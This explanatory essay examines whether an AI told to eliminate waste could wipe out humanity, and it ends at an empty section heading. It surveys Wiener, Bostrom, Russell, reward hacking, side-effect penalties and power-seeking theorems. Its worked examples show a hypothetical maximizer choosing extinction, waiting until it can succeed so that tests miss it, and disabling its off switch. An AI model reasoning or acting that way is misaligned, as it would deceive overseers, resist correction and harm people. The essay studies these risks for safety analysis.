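# Could an AI Told to Clean Up Waste Wipe Out Humanity, and Do Today's Systems Have What That Would Take?

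## What is the scenario, and where does it come from?

The waste scenario is a thought experiment about artificial intelligence (AI). Someone gives a very capable machine the harmless-sounding order to rid the world of waste. The machine works out that nearly all waste comes from people, in households, factories, farms and building sites. It could collect and recycle for ever without finishing, because people would keep producing more. If everyone were dead, the flow would stop and nobody could switch the machine off before the job was done. The machine therefore kills everyone to carry out its order, without hating people or malfunctioning.

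The story ends in extinction, the death of every human being, which is a much narrower outcome than a catastrophe. The writer Tim Urban tells a similar story about a handwriting machine, which a sceptical blogger reproduced in *Examples of Superintelligence Risk* (2017). In it, more than 99 per cent of humanity dies within an hour, and the rest by the end of the day. If the deaths had stopped after the first hour, as many as 80 million people might still have been alive, and humanity would have suffered a catastrophe without going extinct.

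The version about waste has no known original author. Similar stories go back at least to 1960, and several of them have known authors.

### From Wiener to Russell

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and that people can therefore always control it. One of his examples was a checkers program that gave numerical weights to factors such as the value of pieces won and lost, reviewed its past games, and changed the weights to fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat its programmer. The program was an ancestor of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training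 makes those that score well more likely.

Wiener then turned to stories in which magic grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as a payment from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. Wiener thought a learning machine could bring similar harm to a country. If the military trained one on war games whose rules for winning did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing everything else, including national survival. He concluded that people who hand their purposes to a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

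His argument requires only a fast machine and an owner who finds out too late. The machine does not have to be cleverer than people. His most ordinary example is a bottle factory set to maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. The damage in that example is limited, and the factory has no plans of its own.

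In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) considered a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He imagined one whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, which a well-meaning team of programmers could create through a bad mistake in designing its goal system. The machine would turn first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories, and it would resist every attempt to change its goal. Bostrom deliberately chose an arbitrary goal to show that an artificial mind need not have anything like human motives. He wanted a superintelligence's top goal to be friendliness, and he thought the overall risk would be lowest if people built one as soon as possible, with great care.

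Bostrom's machine became known as the paperclip maximizer, and he returned to it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A maximizer is a system that always picks the action with the highest expected score on one measure, however high its score already is.

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) distinguishes final goals from instrumental goals, a distinction that most later discussion uses. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave an example in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, a 2016 Scientific American article that also took up Wiener's warning. A robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee has fetching coffee as its final goal. Because it cannot fetch coffee once someone has switched it off, it also acquires the instrumental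 goal of staying on, even though nobody programmed it to survive.

The closest published scenario to the waste story also comes from Russell. Wells, in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity's downfall?*, reported that Russell asked BBC Radio 4 listeners in 2019 to imagine a very intelligent future climate control system with the task of returning carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial concentration. The system works out that the easiest way is to get rid of all human beings. Russell added that if the machine were forbidden to kill anyone, it might persuade people to have fewer children, which would eliminate humanity more slowly. According to the BBC's *AI could become 'an enemy of the human race' warns expert*, he thought the trouble would come from machines "too competent" at objectives that people had not thought through, and that consciousness had nothing to do with it.

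A few months later, in an interview (Russell and Woodson, 2020), Russell said these stories share what he called the "standard model" of AI, in which people build a machine that is good at achieving objectives and then give it one. King Midas gave the gods an objective in the same way. He asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and he starved.

### Two reasons for people to die

People die for different reasons in these stories. The paperclip maximizer kills them to use their matter and to keep them from interfering, not to reduce their number. Bostrom gave both reasons in a 2012 footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." A machine whose goal was to calculate the digits of pi would have the same two reasons, and so would a machine with almost any other large, open-ended goal.

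In the climate story, people cause the thing the machine has to reduce, so each death counts directly as progress. The waste story works the same way, as does a story from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, which the blogger included in *Examples of Superintelligence Risk*. In that story, a pharmaceutical company sets its algorithms the goal of reducing cancer incidence. They design a drug that prevents cancer so well that the whole world takes it. Years later, a molecular clock inside the compound releases a poison that kills the patients before they are old enough to develop the disease. The system pursued a low count of cancers when the company wanted healthy people. Researchers use the term misalignment for cases like this, where a system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend.

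A machine would need less reasoning to arrive at the idea of wiping out humanity in the waste scenario than in the paperclip scenario. A paperclip maximizer would have to reason about resources, rivals and off switches. A waste machine would only have to infer that fewer people would mean less waste, and it could do so even if it had no interest in its own survival. Under an effective ban on harming people, a paperclip maximizer could look for metal elsewhere, such as on asteroids, but a waste machine would still score better with fewer people, which is the point of Russell's remark about children. The waste machine could also have the paperclip maximizer's motives, because people might stop the clean-up.

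### What kind of machine?

Wiener wrote about programs that played board games, and Bostrom wrote about a superintelligence that nobody had built. The systems at issue in 2026 are mostly language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train a language model on a very large amount of human writing to predict text, then adjust it to answer requests and carry out tasks.

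A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent, a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, when someone gives it tools and lets it run on its own. For instance, after a single request, a model that can use a web browser and a payment card might compare flights, buy a ticket and enter the dates in a calendar.

Agency is the capacity to form plans and act on them over time without being told each step, and it comes in degrees. A chatbot that answers a single question about recycling shows very little. A system that ran a city's refuse collection for a month, and found new routes whenever a truck broke down, would show a good deal. The machine in the waste scenario has an enormous amount, because its owner gives it a one-sentence instruction and it works out the rest itself. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that a general superintelligence would make its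 own plans, and that "autonomous agent" might therefore describe it better than "tool".

### Five steps from the order to extinction

For the waste scenario to come true, five things have to hold of the same system.

1. It holds the goal. Getting rid of waste is something that it pursues, and more than a phrase in its instructions.
2. It holds the goal above everything else, human life and the wishes of its developers included.
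3. It sees that removing people would serve the goal.
4. It is able to kill everyone.
5. Nobody stops it, whether a person, an institution or another machine.

Steps 1 and 2 concern the system's goals, and steps 4 and 5 concern what it could bring about. Step 3 is the least demanding. It requires only understanding that a plan would work, which is far from adopting it. Anyone who has followed the story has already taken this step, and a language model whose training text contains such stories can presumably retell them.

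The scenario fails if any step fails, but the steps are not independent. A more capable system is more likely to pass steps 3 and 4, and it is harder to stop. Whether greater capability also makes steps 1 and 2 more likely is a separate question. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from the 2012 paper, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. People usually cite the thesis to warn that an intelligent machine need not be kind, but it also implies that such a machine need not be obsessed with waste. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, and the minds that a particular training method tends to produce may be a small and unrepresentative selection.

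The published stories also assume most of the five steps. Bostrom assumed steps 1 and 2 by using the words "sole goal". Steps 4 and 5 follow from his account of a superintelligence, which he thought could quite possibly kill all other agents or block their attempts to interfere. Russell set his climate machine in the future and made it very intelligent. As thought experiments, these stories can legitimately show what would follow if such a machine existed, but they are not evidence that one does. Bostrom remarked that IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, was not a superintelligence because it was clever at only one thing.

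This may be why the stories persuade some readers but not others. The blogger who collected them in 2017 had asked for a single example of which one could say "yes, I see how that could happen", and had never found one. Critics could always ask "but why would you" or "why wouldn't you just". The first question is an objection to the goal, and so to steps 1 and 2. The second usually proposes an off switch or some other safeguard, so it is an objection to step 5.

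### The objection

A critic can accept this logic and still argue that it does not apply to any system in use today. On this view, current models do not meet steps 1 and 2 because of how developers train them, and they lack the abilities that step 4 requires.

Wiener, Bostrom and Russell all picture a machine whose only purpose is one that someone has put into it. A language model isn't given the goal of eliminating waste in this way. It receives the order as a sentence, after training, and interprets it using what it has learned from human writing, in which people take for granted that a beach is cleaned for the bathers. Its developers have also trained it to be useful and to refuse requests that would hurt people. If asked to eliminate waste, it will write about recycling, packaging and landfill, and it won't keep pursuing the goal after the task is over. Bostrom judged in 2012 that a single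 simple goal would be easier to build into a machine than anything resembling human values. The critic can reply that the opposite seems true of language models. They gain a broad familiarity with what people value from their training text, while developers would have to deliberately create an overriding drive to remove waste.

Bostrom and Russell, who both raised the alarm, also offer some support for this. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that people might enlist a superintelligence to work out what they really meant by a request. Russell, in his Scientific American article, expected machines to learn a great deal about human values from written and filmed records of people's behaviour. He thought manufacturers would have a commercial reason to make sure of it, because one domestic robot that cooked the family cat would put the industry out of business. But a system can know what people want and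 still act otherwise. The critic has to show that training shapes what models do, which is harder to establish than what they know.

The other half of the objection is that a language model would be unable to kill every human being, even if it had somehow acquired the waste machine's goal. It would have to complete its plan despite resistance from governments, armies and eight billion people, and it would need the physical means to kill people everywhere on Earth. Language models act through computers, make mistakes, and run in data centres that people supply with power and repairs.

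Either half would be enough to keep the scenario from coming true, but limits on ability tend to shrink as developers improve their systems. Russell made this point in the interview with Russell and Woodson when he said that a chess program never thinks of bribing the referee or hypnotising its opponent because it is too stupid. The claim about training could remain true however much systems improve, provided that it holds for far more capable models and in situations unlike those in which developers trained and tested them.

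## How could an order to remove waste lead a machine to remove people?

The machine in the waste scenario is a planner, a program that chooses between plans by scoring their results. It predicts how the world would look after each plan, scores that outcome, and carries out the plan with the highest score. If a plan could turn out in several ways, the planner multiplies the score of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the products to get the plan's expected score.

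This is a standard idea in computer science. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define a rational agent as one that selects the action expected to maximise its performance measure (their term for the score), given what it has perceived and any knowledge it already has.

This procedure doesn't check whether a plan is decent. If the score is the percentage by which the world's yearly waste falls, a plan loses no points for killing people. Researchers call such a score a misspecified objective, because it leaves out something its designers care about. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early list of research problems in the field, explains that an objective covering only one aspect of the world is implicitly indifferent to the rest, so a machine might cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task.

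The amount of waste produced each year is the number of people multiplied by the average amount each person throws away. The World Bank's *What a Waste 3.0* estimates that in 2022 the world produced 2.56 billion tonnes of municipal waste, which is roughly what households, shops and offices throw away, and that it will produce 3.86 billion tonnes a year by 2050 if nothing changes. The United Nations Environment Programme's estimate is lower for 2023, at 2.1 billion tonnes, but similar for 2050. The World Bank's *Ten Charts that Explain the Global Waste Crisis* gives an average of 0.88 kilograms per person per day, which comes to about 2.57 billion tonnes a year for eight billion people. Governments try to reduce the amount per person, but an AI that judges its plans only by total waste has no reason to avoid reducing the number of people.

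### A worked example

Suppose the planner has only two plans. Plan A is better recycling, which is certain to cut waste by 60 per cent and so scores 60. Plan B is to kill everyone. It succeeds with probability p, in which case waste falls by 100 per cent and the plan scores 100. If it fails, people switch the machine off, waste doesn't fall at all, and the plan scores 0. The expected score of Plan B is

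100 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 100p

A maximizer chooses Plan B only when 100p is greater than 60, which means when p is above 0.6.

The numbers are invented, but the comparison would work the same way with others. At p = 0.01, trying to kill everyone has an expected score of 1 and recycling scores 60, so the machine recycles. At p = 0.61, trying to kill everyone has an expected score of 61, so the machine tries it to gain one expected point. The objective is the same in both cases and becomes lethal only when the machine is capable enough.

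The machine's owner could not discover this by watching it recycle, because a machine with p at 0.59 behaves exactly like one that values human life. If the machine can wait, its best course may be to recycle for years while p rises and then switch to Plan B. The threshold also depends on how much waste the harmless plan could remove. If recycling could cut waste by 95 per cent, Plan B would need p above 0.95.

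The obvious repair is to deduct points for killing. Let the machine lose k points whenever it chooses Plan B, whether or not the plan succeeds. Plan B then wins only if 100p − k is greater than 60, so the condition becomes

p > (60 + k) / 100

With k = 20, the machine does better with Plan B only if p is above 0.8. With k = 40 or more, p would have to be above 1, which is impossible, so the machine never does better with Plan B, however capable it becomes.

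To choose k, the designer has to know how much more Plan B could score than Plan A. Suppose the score adds up the cut in waste over ten years but subtracts the penalty only once. Plan A now scores 600 and a successful Plan B scores 1,000. A penalty of 40 raises the threshold only from 0.6 to 0.64, and the designer would need a penalty of 400 to rule Plan B out. Over a hundred years, the penalty would have to be 4,000. If the objective has no end date, any fixed penalty eventually becomes too small to matter.

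A larger penalty would still cover only Plan B. In a variant of Russell's climate story, the machine persuades people to have fewer children, which gives the planner a Plan C that kills nobody. If people stop having children altogether, waste falls to zero when the last of them dies, and the machine never incurs the penalty for killing. Wells discussed Russell's story alongside the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Such a law works only if people and robots agree on what harm is, and persuading a couple not to have a child injures nobody who exists. The designer can penalize Plan C too, but must think of it first.

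Plan C is slow, so whether it scores highest depends on the period the score covers. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that a maximizer has reason to change the world drastically only if its objective gives enough weight to the distant future. If the score covers the next ten years, recycling scores higher because most people alive today will keep producing waste throughout that time. If it instead covers waste produced in 2200, Plan C could score close to 100.

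### What cleaning machines do with a bad score

Long before anyone had a capable cleaning machine, textbooks used the idea of one to show how an agent can meet a poorly chosen measure of success in unwanted ways. In a footnote in *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) warned that if success means the amount of dirt cleaned up, a clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. In the later version in *Intelligent Agents*, a vacuum agent is scored by the dirt it collects in an eight-hour shift, so it cleans the floor, dumps the dirt out and cleans it up again. The chapter's remedy is to award a point for each clean square at each moment, perhaps with a deduction for electricity and noise. Its general rule is that designers should score what they want in the environment, not how they think the agent should behave.

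A waste machine that earned points for every tonne it collected might dump its load and collect it again. It would be useless, but its score would benefit from people continuing to produce waste. A score based on how little waste the world produces is closer to what the textbook recommends, but it makes people a problem because they produce waste. The vacuum agent's world has only two squares and nobody living on them, so there is little to want there besides a clean floor. In a world with people, we want many other things too.

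Amodei and colleagues describe an office-cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way. The broken vase is a side effect, a change that the objective neither rewards nor penalises. If the robot is scored on how few messes it sees, it might also switch off its vision, cover messes with something it can't see through, or hide from people who would tell it about new ones. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

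Reward hacking is related to the waste scenario but also makes it less plausible. If the machine were scored using official statistics or landfill sensors, forging the readings would probably be much easier than killing eight billion people. The scenario works best if the machine's goal is to reduce waste itself rather than a reading of it. A machine concerned only with the reading might still try to stop people from correcting it, but it would have no particular reason to reduce the number of people.

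*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives an exact test for such scores, using the example of a household robot. Suppose cleaning the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3. Cleaning the kitchen alone is then worth more than cleaning the attic and bedroom together (2.5), but a simplified score of one point per room would send the robot to the attic and bedroom. In this setting, designers can expect trouble from a simplified score exactly when it ranks any two sets of rooms in the opposite order to their true values. The waste score fails the same kind of test because it ranks extinction above recycling, the reverse of how people rank them. Even if it ranked every other pair of outcomes correctly, it could still be lethal in a machine able to cause extinction.

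### How the wording changes the result

"Eliminate waste" can mean several things, and they do not all give the machine a reason to kill.

If the order is to remove the waste that exists today, the amount is fixed. Killing people would not reduce it, so the machine would gain nothing from their deaths. People might still die as a side effect, for instance from smoke if the machine burned everything in the open to finish sooner. Once that waste is gone, the job is finished and the machine has nothing more to gain.

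An order to stop new waste is more dangerous than an order to remove existing waste, because new waste comes from people. The worked example uses an order to stop new waste, and each further percentage point counts as much as the last.

A fixed target by a date removes the reward for going further than necessary. One World Bank scenario caps yearly waste at current levels despite growth in population and the economy. In 2050, waste would be about a third lower than if nothing changed. If the machine scores 1 for meeting such a target and 0 for missing it, it gets no credit for beating it. Plan A cuts waste by 60 per cent, so it meets the target for certain and scores 1. Plan B, killing everyone, has an expected score of p, its probability of success. Since p can't exceed 1, the machine has no reason to prefer Plan B, however capable it is.

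But a fixed target protects people only while a harmless plan can meet it. If the target rises to a 70 per cent cut, recycling is certain to miss it and scores 0. Plan B still scores p, so the machine chooses it whenever p is above zero, even at one in a million. An ordinary maximizer would not choose Plan B at those odds. "Zero waste by 2050" could well be such a target. Some danger remains even with a modest target, because real plans are never certain. If recycling had a 95 per cent chance of meeting the target, a machine maximizing its chance of success would switch to Plan B once p rose above 0.95.

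The deeper problem is the search for the best possible plan, and a machine can pursue a goal without that search. Grace describes systems that push towards an outcome without looking for new ways to bring it about. Her example is a house-tidying machine built from a huge number of "if this, then that" rules, which could keep a house tidy for years without being able to come up with a strange plan. She also notes that exact maximization takes more computation than any physical system can perform, so everything that pursues goals, including people, falls short of it. She suggests that buyers might prefer systems that don't fully maximize, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. How closely today's models resemble a machine that searches for the best plan depends on their training.

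### Penalising side effects

The penalty k applied to one forbidden plan. Amodei and colleagues doubted that designers could list every "vase" in advance, and suggested penalising change to the environment in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, developed a version for reinforcement learning at the AI company DeepMind. At each step, the agent receives

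r − β × d

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline, and β sets how heavily that counts.

Choosing the baseline is hard. If the baseline is the world as the agent found it, the agent has a reason to prevent people from changing anything. In a simulated sushi restaurant, agents with this baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt, which stopped a customer from eating it. If the baseline is the world as it would have been had the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its own good work. Some agents saved a vase from falling off a belt, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. Both faults disappeared when Krakovna and colleagues compared each action with doing nothing at that moment.

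For d, they proposed relative reachability. A state is one complete arrangement of the agent's world, and its reachability is a number between 0, if the agent can no longer get there, and 1, if it is there already. The measure is

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline, x) − R(now, x), 0)

where the sum runs over all N states x, R(baseline, x) is how reachable x would have been from the baseline, and R(now, x) is how reachable it is from the present state. In words, d is the average loss of options. Breaking a vase closes off every state in which the vase is whole. Breaking a hundred vases closes off more, whereas a simpler measure that asks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline gives one vase and a hundred the same penalty.

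Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised the idea as attainable utility preservation. Their agent has a set of auxiliary objectives besides its task, and it loses points whenever an action changes how well it could pursue them:

penalty = λ × Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

Here Qᵢ is the score that the agent could still attain on the i-th auxiliary objective after acting or after doing nothing, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The auxiliary objectives can be random. In tests on small simulated grids, five were enough to produce cautious behaviour, such as not pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck. The proposed explanation is that an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many others, including the goal the designer should have specified.

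The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that escapes being switched off has gained ability. Even so, the simplest version of the agent disabled its off switch. It compared its action with doing nothing for only one step, but the shutdown was due two steps later. In the paper's illustration of the problem, this comparison gives a penalty of 1, while a comparison with the shutdown itself would give 250 at the settings used. Looking further ahead corrects the error in that case. Plan C might avoid a large penalty in the same way over a much longer timescale, because a single conversation about family size changes almost nothing in the short run.

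Two examples from Krakovna and colleagues show what these penalties are for. An agent crossing a room should walk round a vase, even if that takes slightly longer. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, and the penalty shouldn't prevent that. The designer therefore sets β so that the penalty outweighs the small gain from a short cut through the vase but not the large reward for the omelette. In the waste scenario, people are like the eggs, because the agent is rewarded for getting rid of them.

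In the worked example, a suitable penalty is much easier to find when the deaths are a by-product of cutting waste than when they are the means of cutting it. Say that recycling disturbs the world by an amount a, killing everyone disturbs it by b, and Plan B is certain to succeed. The penalty's weight, β, must be high enough for recycling to score better than Plan B (60 − βa > 100 − βb), but low enough for recycling to score better than doing nothing (60 − βa > 0). Some value of β meets both conditions only if a is less than 0.6 times b. Now suppose instead that everyone would die as a by-product of a fast, poisonous way of treating rubbish, which cuts waste by 61 per cent rather than 60. A suitable β then exists whenever a is less than about 0.98 times b.

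It might hold in the waste scenario too. Extinction closes off every future with people in it, which ought to make b very large. But relative reachability gives all states equal weight, while people care about some much more than others, as Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge. Rebuilding the world's economy so that it throws away 60 per cent less is also an enormous change. A cautious designer could increase the penalty, but the machine might then do nothing. Turner and colleagues found that with λ above 1, their agent never ended an episode by reaching its goal.

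None of this is ready for a machine acting in the real world. Krakovna and colleagues write that the exact form of their measure cannot practically be computed for anything more complex than simulated grids. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents when evaluating finished systems. Some external tools also restrict an agent while it runs. One of them, POLAR, blocks actions that would be hard to reverse.

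### Wouldn't a clever machine know what was meant?

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker calls all stories of this kind "self-refuting". He argues that they require people gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require a machine that can work out how to transmute elements and rewire brains, yet causes havoc through basic misunderstandings. Pinker considers the ability to choose an action that best satisfies conflicting goals to be part of intelligence, so engineers could not forget to install it. By this reasoning, a machine able to outwit all of humanity would surely know that someone who asks for less waste does not want to die.

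The machine would surely know what its owner meant, but the planner uses that knowledge only to predict what will happen. The score still counts only waste. The machine predicts that its owner will be horrified and try to switch it off, so it lowers its estimate of p or looks for a plan that the owner won't notice in time. A tax lawyer can likewise understand what a legislature intended and still file a return that exploits the wording.

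Pinker himself supplies the premise for this reply earlier in the same essay, where he writes that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He means that a clever machine doesn't have to want to dominate anyone, but by the same reasoning it doesn't have to want what its owner wants. Commenters on a forum post, *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, wondered whether he had read about Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which the quoted sentence comes close to stating.

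His point about testing is stronger, because people do test machines before relying on them. When a critic objected that Russell worries about badly designed goals, Pinker (2019) replied in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* that Russell had also listed five ways the risks would be managed. This is a reason to expect that people will prevent the disaster, but it doesn't show that the story contradicts itself. Tests can also mislead, as in the worked example, where a machine that can't yet carry out Plan B will pass any test that consists of watching it recycle. A useful test would have to convince the machine that Plan B would work.

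Pinker's argument about understanding has force when a machine receives its order as a sentence and aims to do what the speaker wants. Understanding then helps determine what the machine pursues, so a cleverer machine should make fewer mistakes of this kind. The argument has less force when a designer writes the score as a formula and the machine only later learns what people are like, because nothing it learns will change the formula. Grace adds that people who write down human values from memory may leave out something essential, as a child drawing a face may leave out the nose, but systems that learn faces from photographs hardly ever do. A machine that learned its goals from human examples might be just as unlikely to leave out people's wish to stay alive.

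## Would a capable system seek power over people whatever its goal?

Like the paperclip maximizer, the waste machine has a reason to harm people because they might switch it off before it finishes. This second route to harm doesn't depend on an order that makes people the problem.

The worked example can include this risk. Recycling still scores 60 if the machine keeps running, but there is now a probability q that people will switch it off at the start, leaving it with a score of 0. The expected score of recycling falls to 60 × (1 − q). Alternatively, the machine could first disable its off switch, which would cost it c points in lost recycling. It does better to disable the switch when

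60 − c > 60 × (1 − q), or more simply c < 60q

If q is 0.1, the machine gains by disabling the switch at any cost below 6 points, whether the points count digits of pi or cups of coffee. But the machine may do better to leave the switch alone if the switch is well guarded, which makes c high, or if the owner hardly ever uses it, which makes q low.

### Different goals, similar means

Bostrom's argument for expecting this behaviour combines two claims. One is the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) connects it with the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who argued that reason serves the passions and can't produce a passion by itself. By the same logic, a highly intelligent machine whose goal is to make paperclips would not necessarily abandon that goal for another.

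The other claim is instrumental convergence, that systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same instrumental goals. Steve Omohundro set out the idea in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), where a drive means a tendency that a system will have unless someone specifically counteracts it. He and Bostrom, who wrote in 2012, both expected an advanced system to try to survive, keep its goals, improve itself and acquire resources. Russell's coffee robot, for example, has a reason to survive. A machine built to reduce waste has a reason to keep that goal, because it would reduce less waste if someone reprogrammed it to paint murals. More trucks and computers would help it, and they would also help a machine with a quite different task.

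Philosophers dispute some items on this list. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so dropping it isn't a failure to take the means to any goal the agent has.

Together, the two claims imply that we might be able to predict that a future machine will resist us even if we knew nothing about its goals.

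### What Turner and colleagues proved

Critics have objected that this argument projects human ambition onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the point mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

Their agent acts in a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action, which moves it to another state or leaves it where it is. A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent receives as a reward each time it visits that state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount rate, γ, so a higher γ gives future rewards more weight. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible after discounting.

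Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In symbols, the power of a state s is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer change it. The formula averages over many possible reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

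Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can settle in either of two states will pick the better one, so its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most reward functions" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues take a reward function and shuffle the numbers it assigns to states in every possible way. They then count the shuffles under which each of two options is better. An option is better for most reward functions if its count is at least as high as the other's, whichever reward function they start with.

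The main theorem of "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another set, with the states relabelled, such agents tend to end up in the larger set. This means they tend to avoid staying forever in any one particular state, such as shutdown. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's actual scoring.

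A small example, which is not in the paper, shows why. A machine can move in one step to any of four end states, where it will stay forever. In one it is switched off, and in the others it sorts rubbish, draws maps or plays chess. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best policy avoids shutdown three times in four. Counting the ways to assign four different rewards to the states gives the same answer, since shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6 of the 24.

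If a goal is picked at random and there are n end states other than shutdown, the best policy avoids shutdown with probability n/(n + 1). That is 90 per cent for nine other states and 99 per cent for ninety-nine. This happens even if the machine has no fear of death, because shutdown is only one of many outcomes and a random goal will probably favour another.

The end states are set equally far away because an agent that discounts the future may choose a nearby state over a better one far away. Even for an agent that doesn't discount, the route to more power may not be the best one. In one environment that Turner and colleagues describe, a move to a state with a power of 3/4 has only a one-in-three chance of being optimal. The alternative, which leads to a state with a power of 2/3, is optimal the rest of the time because seeking power is a detour for most goals there.

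### From optimal agents to trained ones

The theorem applies to agents that act optimally in a finite world they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues write that real tasks are often only partly observable, that trained systems are rarely optimal, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent machines will seek power. Designers also try to choose good reward functions rather than picking them at random. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, which is the claim most relevant to human safety.

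Turner has since become more critical of this way of thinking. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called maximising an objective "an unnatural or improper frame" for producing the properties people want from advanced AI. On his website, TurnTrout, he says the focus on optimal policies is misleading for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

Turner prefers a later paper, written with Prasad Tadepalli, which he thinks has a chance of applying to realistic agents and training. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* drops the assumption of optimality and considers many ways of making decisions, including random ones and ones that depend on learning. Turner and Tadepalli conclude that a decision-making process need only be retargetable to produce a tendency to seek power, meaning roughly that a change in its settings can redirect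 it from one outcome to another. This answers the complaint that no real system is optimal, but the result covers many possible settings, and the ones developers actually choose could be unusual.

### How much power would a system want?

Even a real tendency to seek power might be harmless. People look for better-paid jobs without trying to rule the world. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that discussions of AI risk often run together:

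1. Power would help with many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue it.
3. They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control of its future.

Arguments for catastrophe, such as Joe Carlsmith's, which Thorstad examines, need all three. Thorstad accepts that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals may similarly want power but refuse to get it in a way that badly harms its other goals.

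Thorstad argues that the existing arguments establish at most that many agents would pursue some power. One argument starts from the difficulty of giving machines the right goals. He agrees that small errors are likely, but says a machine that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned without being dangerous. To be dangerous, the machine would have to give human control far too little weight, or give something else so much weight that an achievable gain in it outweighs the loss of human control. He finds such errors easy to imagine when designers must write a goal as a simple formula, but much less likely in systems that understand instructions and moral reasons, as a chat model he questioned seemed to do.

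He isn't persuaded by the theorem either. Avoiding shutdown isn't the same as taking over. Power in the theorem's sense means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, so a machine that wanted to save the whales would seek it too.

He also attacks the counting with an invented place called Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If 96 such states were added to the four in the small case, all equally near, Dreamland would be the best choice 96 times out of 100. If the counting is sound, designers could keep machines harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If a clever machine would see that these states are much alike and value them alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, and so is treating shutdown as just one state among many.

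Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about an agent by shuffling its goal. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street, or rob, blackmail or murder her, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. As in the small case, 18 of the 24 ways of shuffling the numbers would make a crime his first choice. But his values came from his upbringing rather than a random shuffle, so he doesn't have a three-in-four chance of turning criminal. Thorstad thinks a superintelligence could learn that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity even if its training were far from perfect.

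This is a good objection to treating the theorem's result as a forecast. But it has the same problem as Pinker's argument about understanding, because a machine can learn what is right without having it as a goal.

### Goals drawn at random

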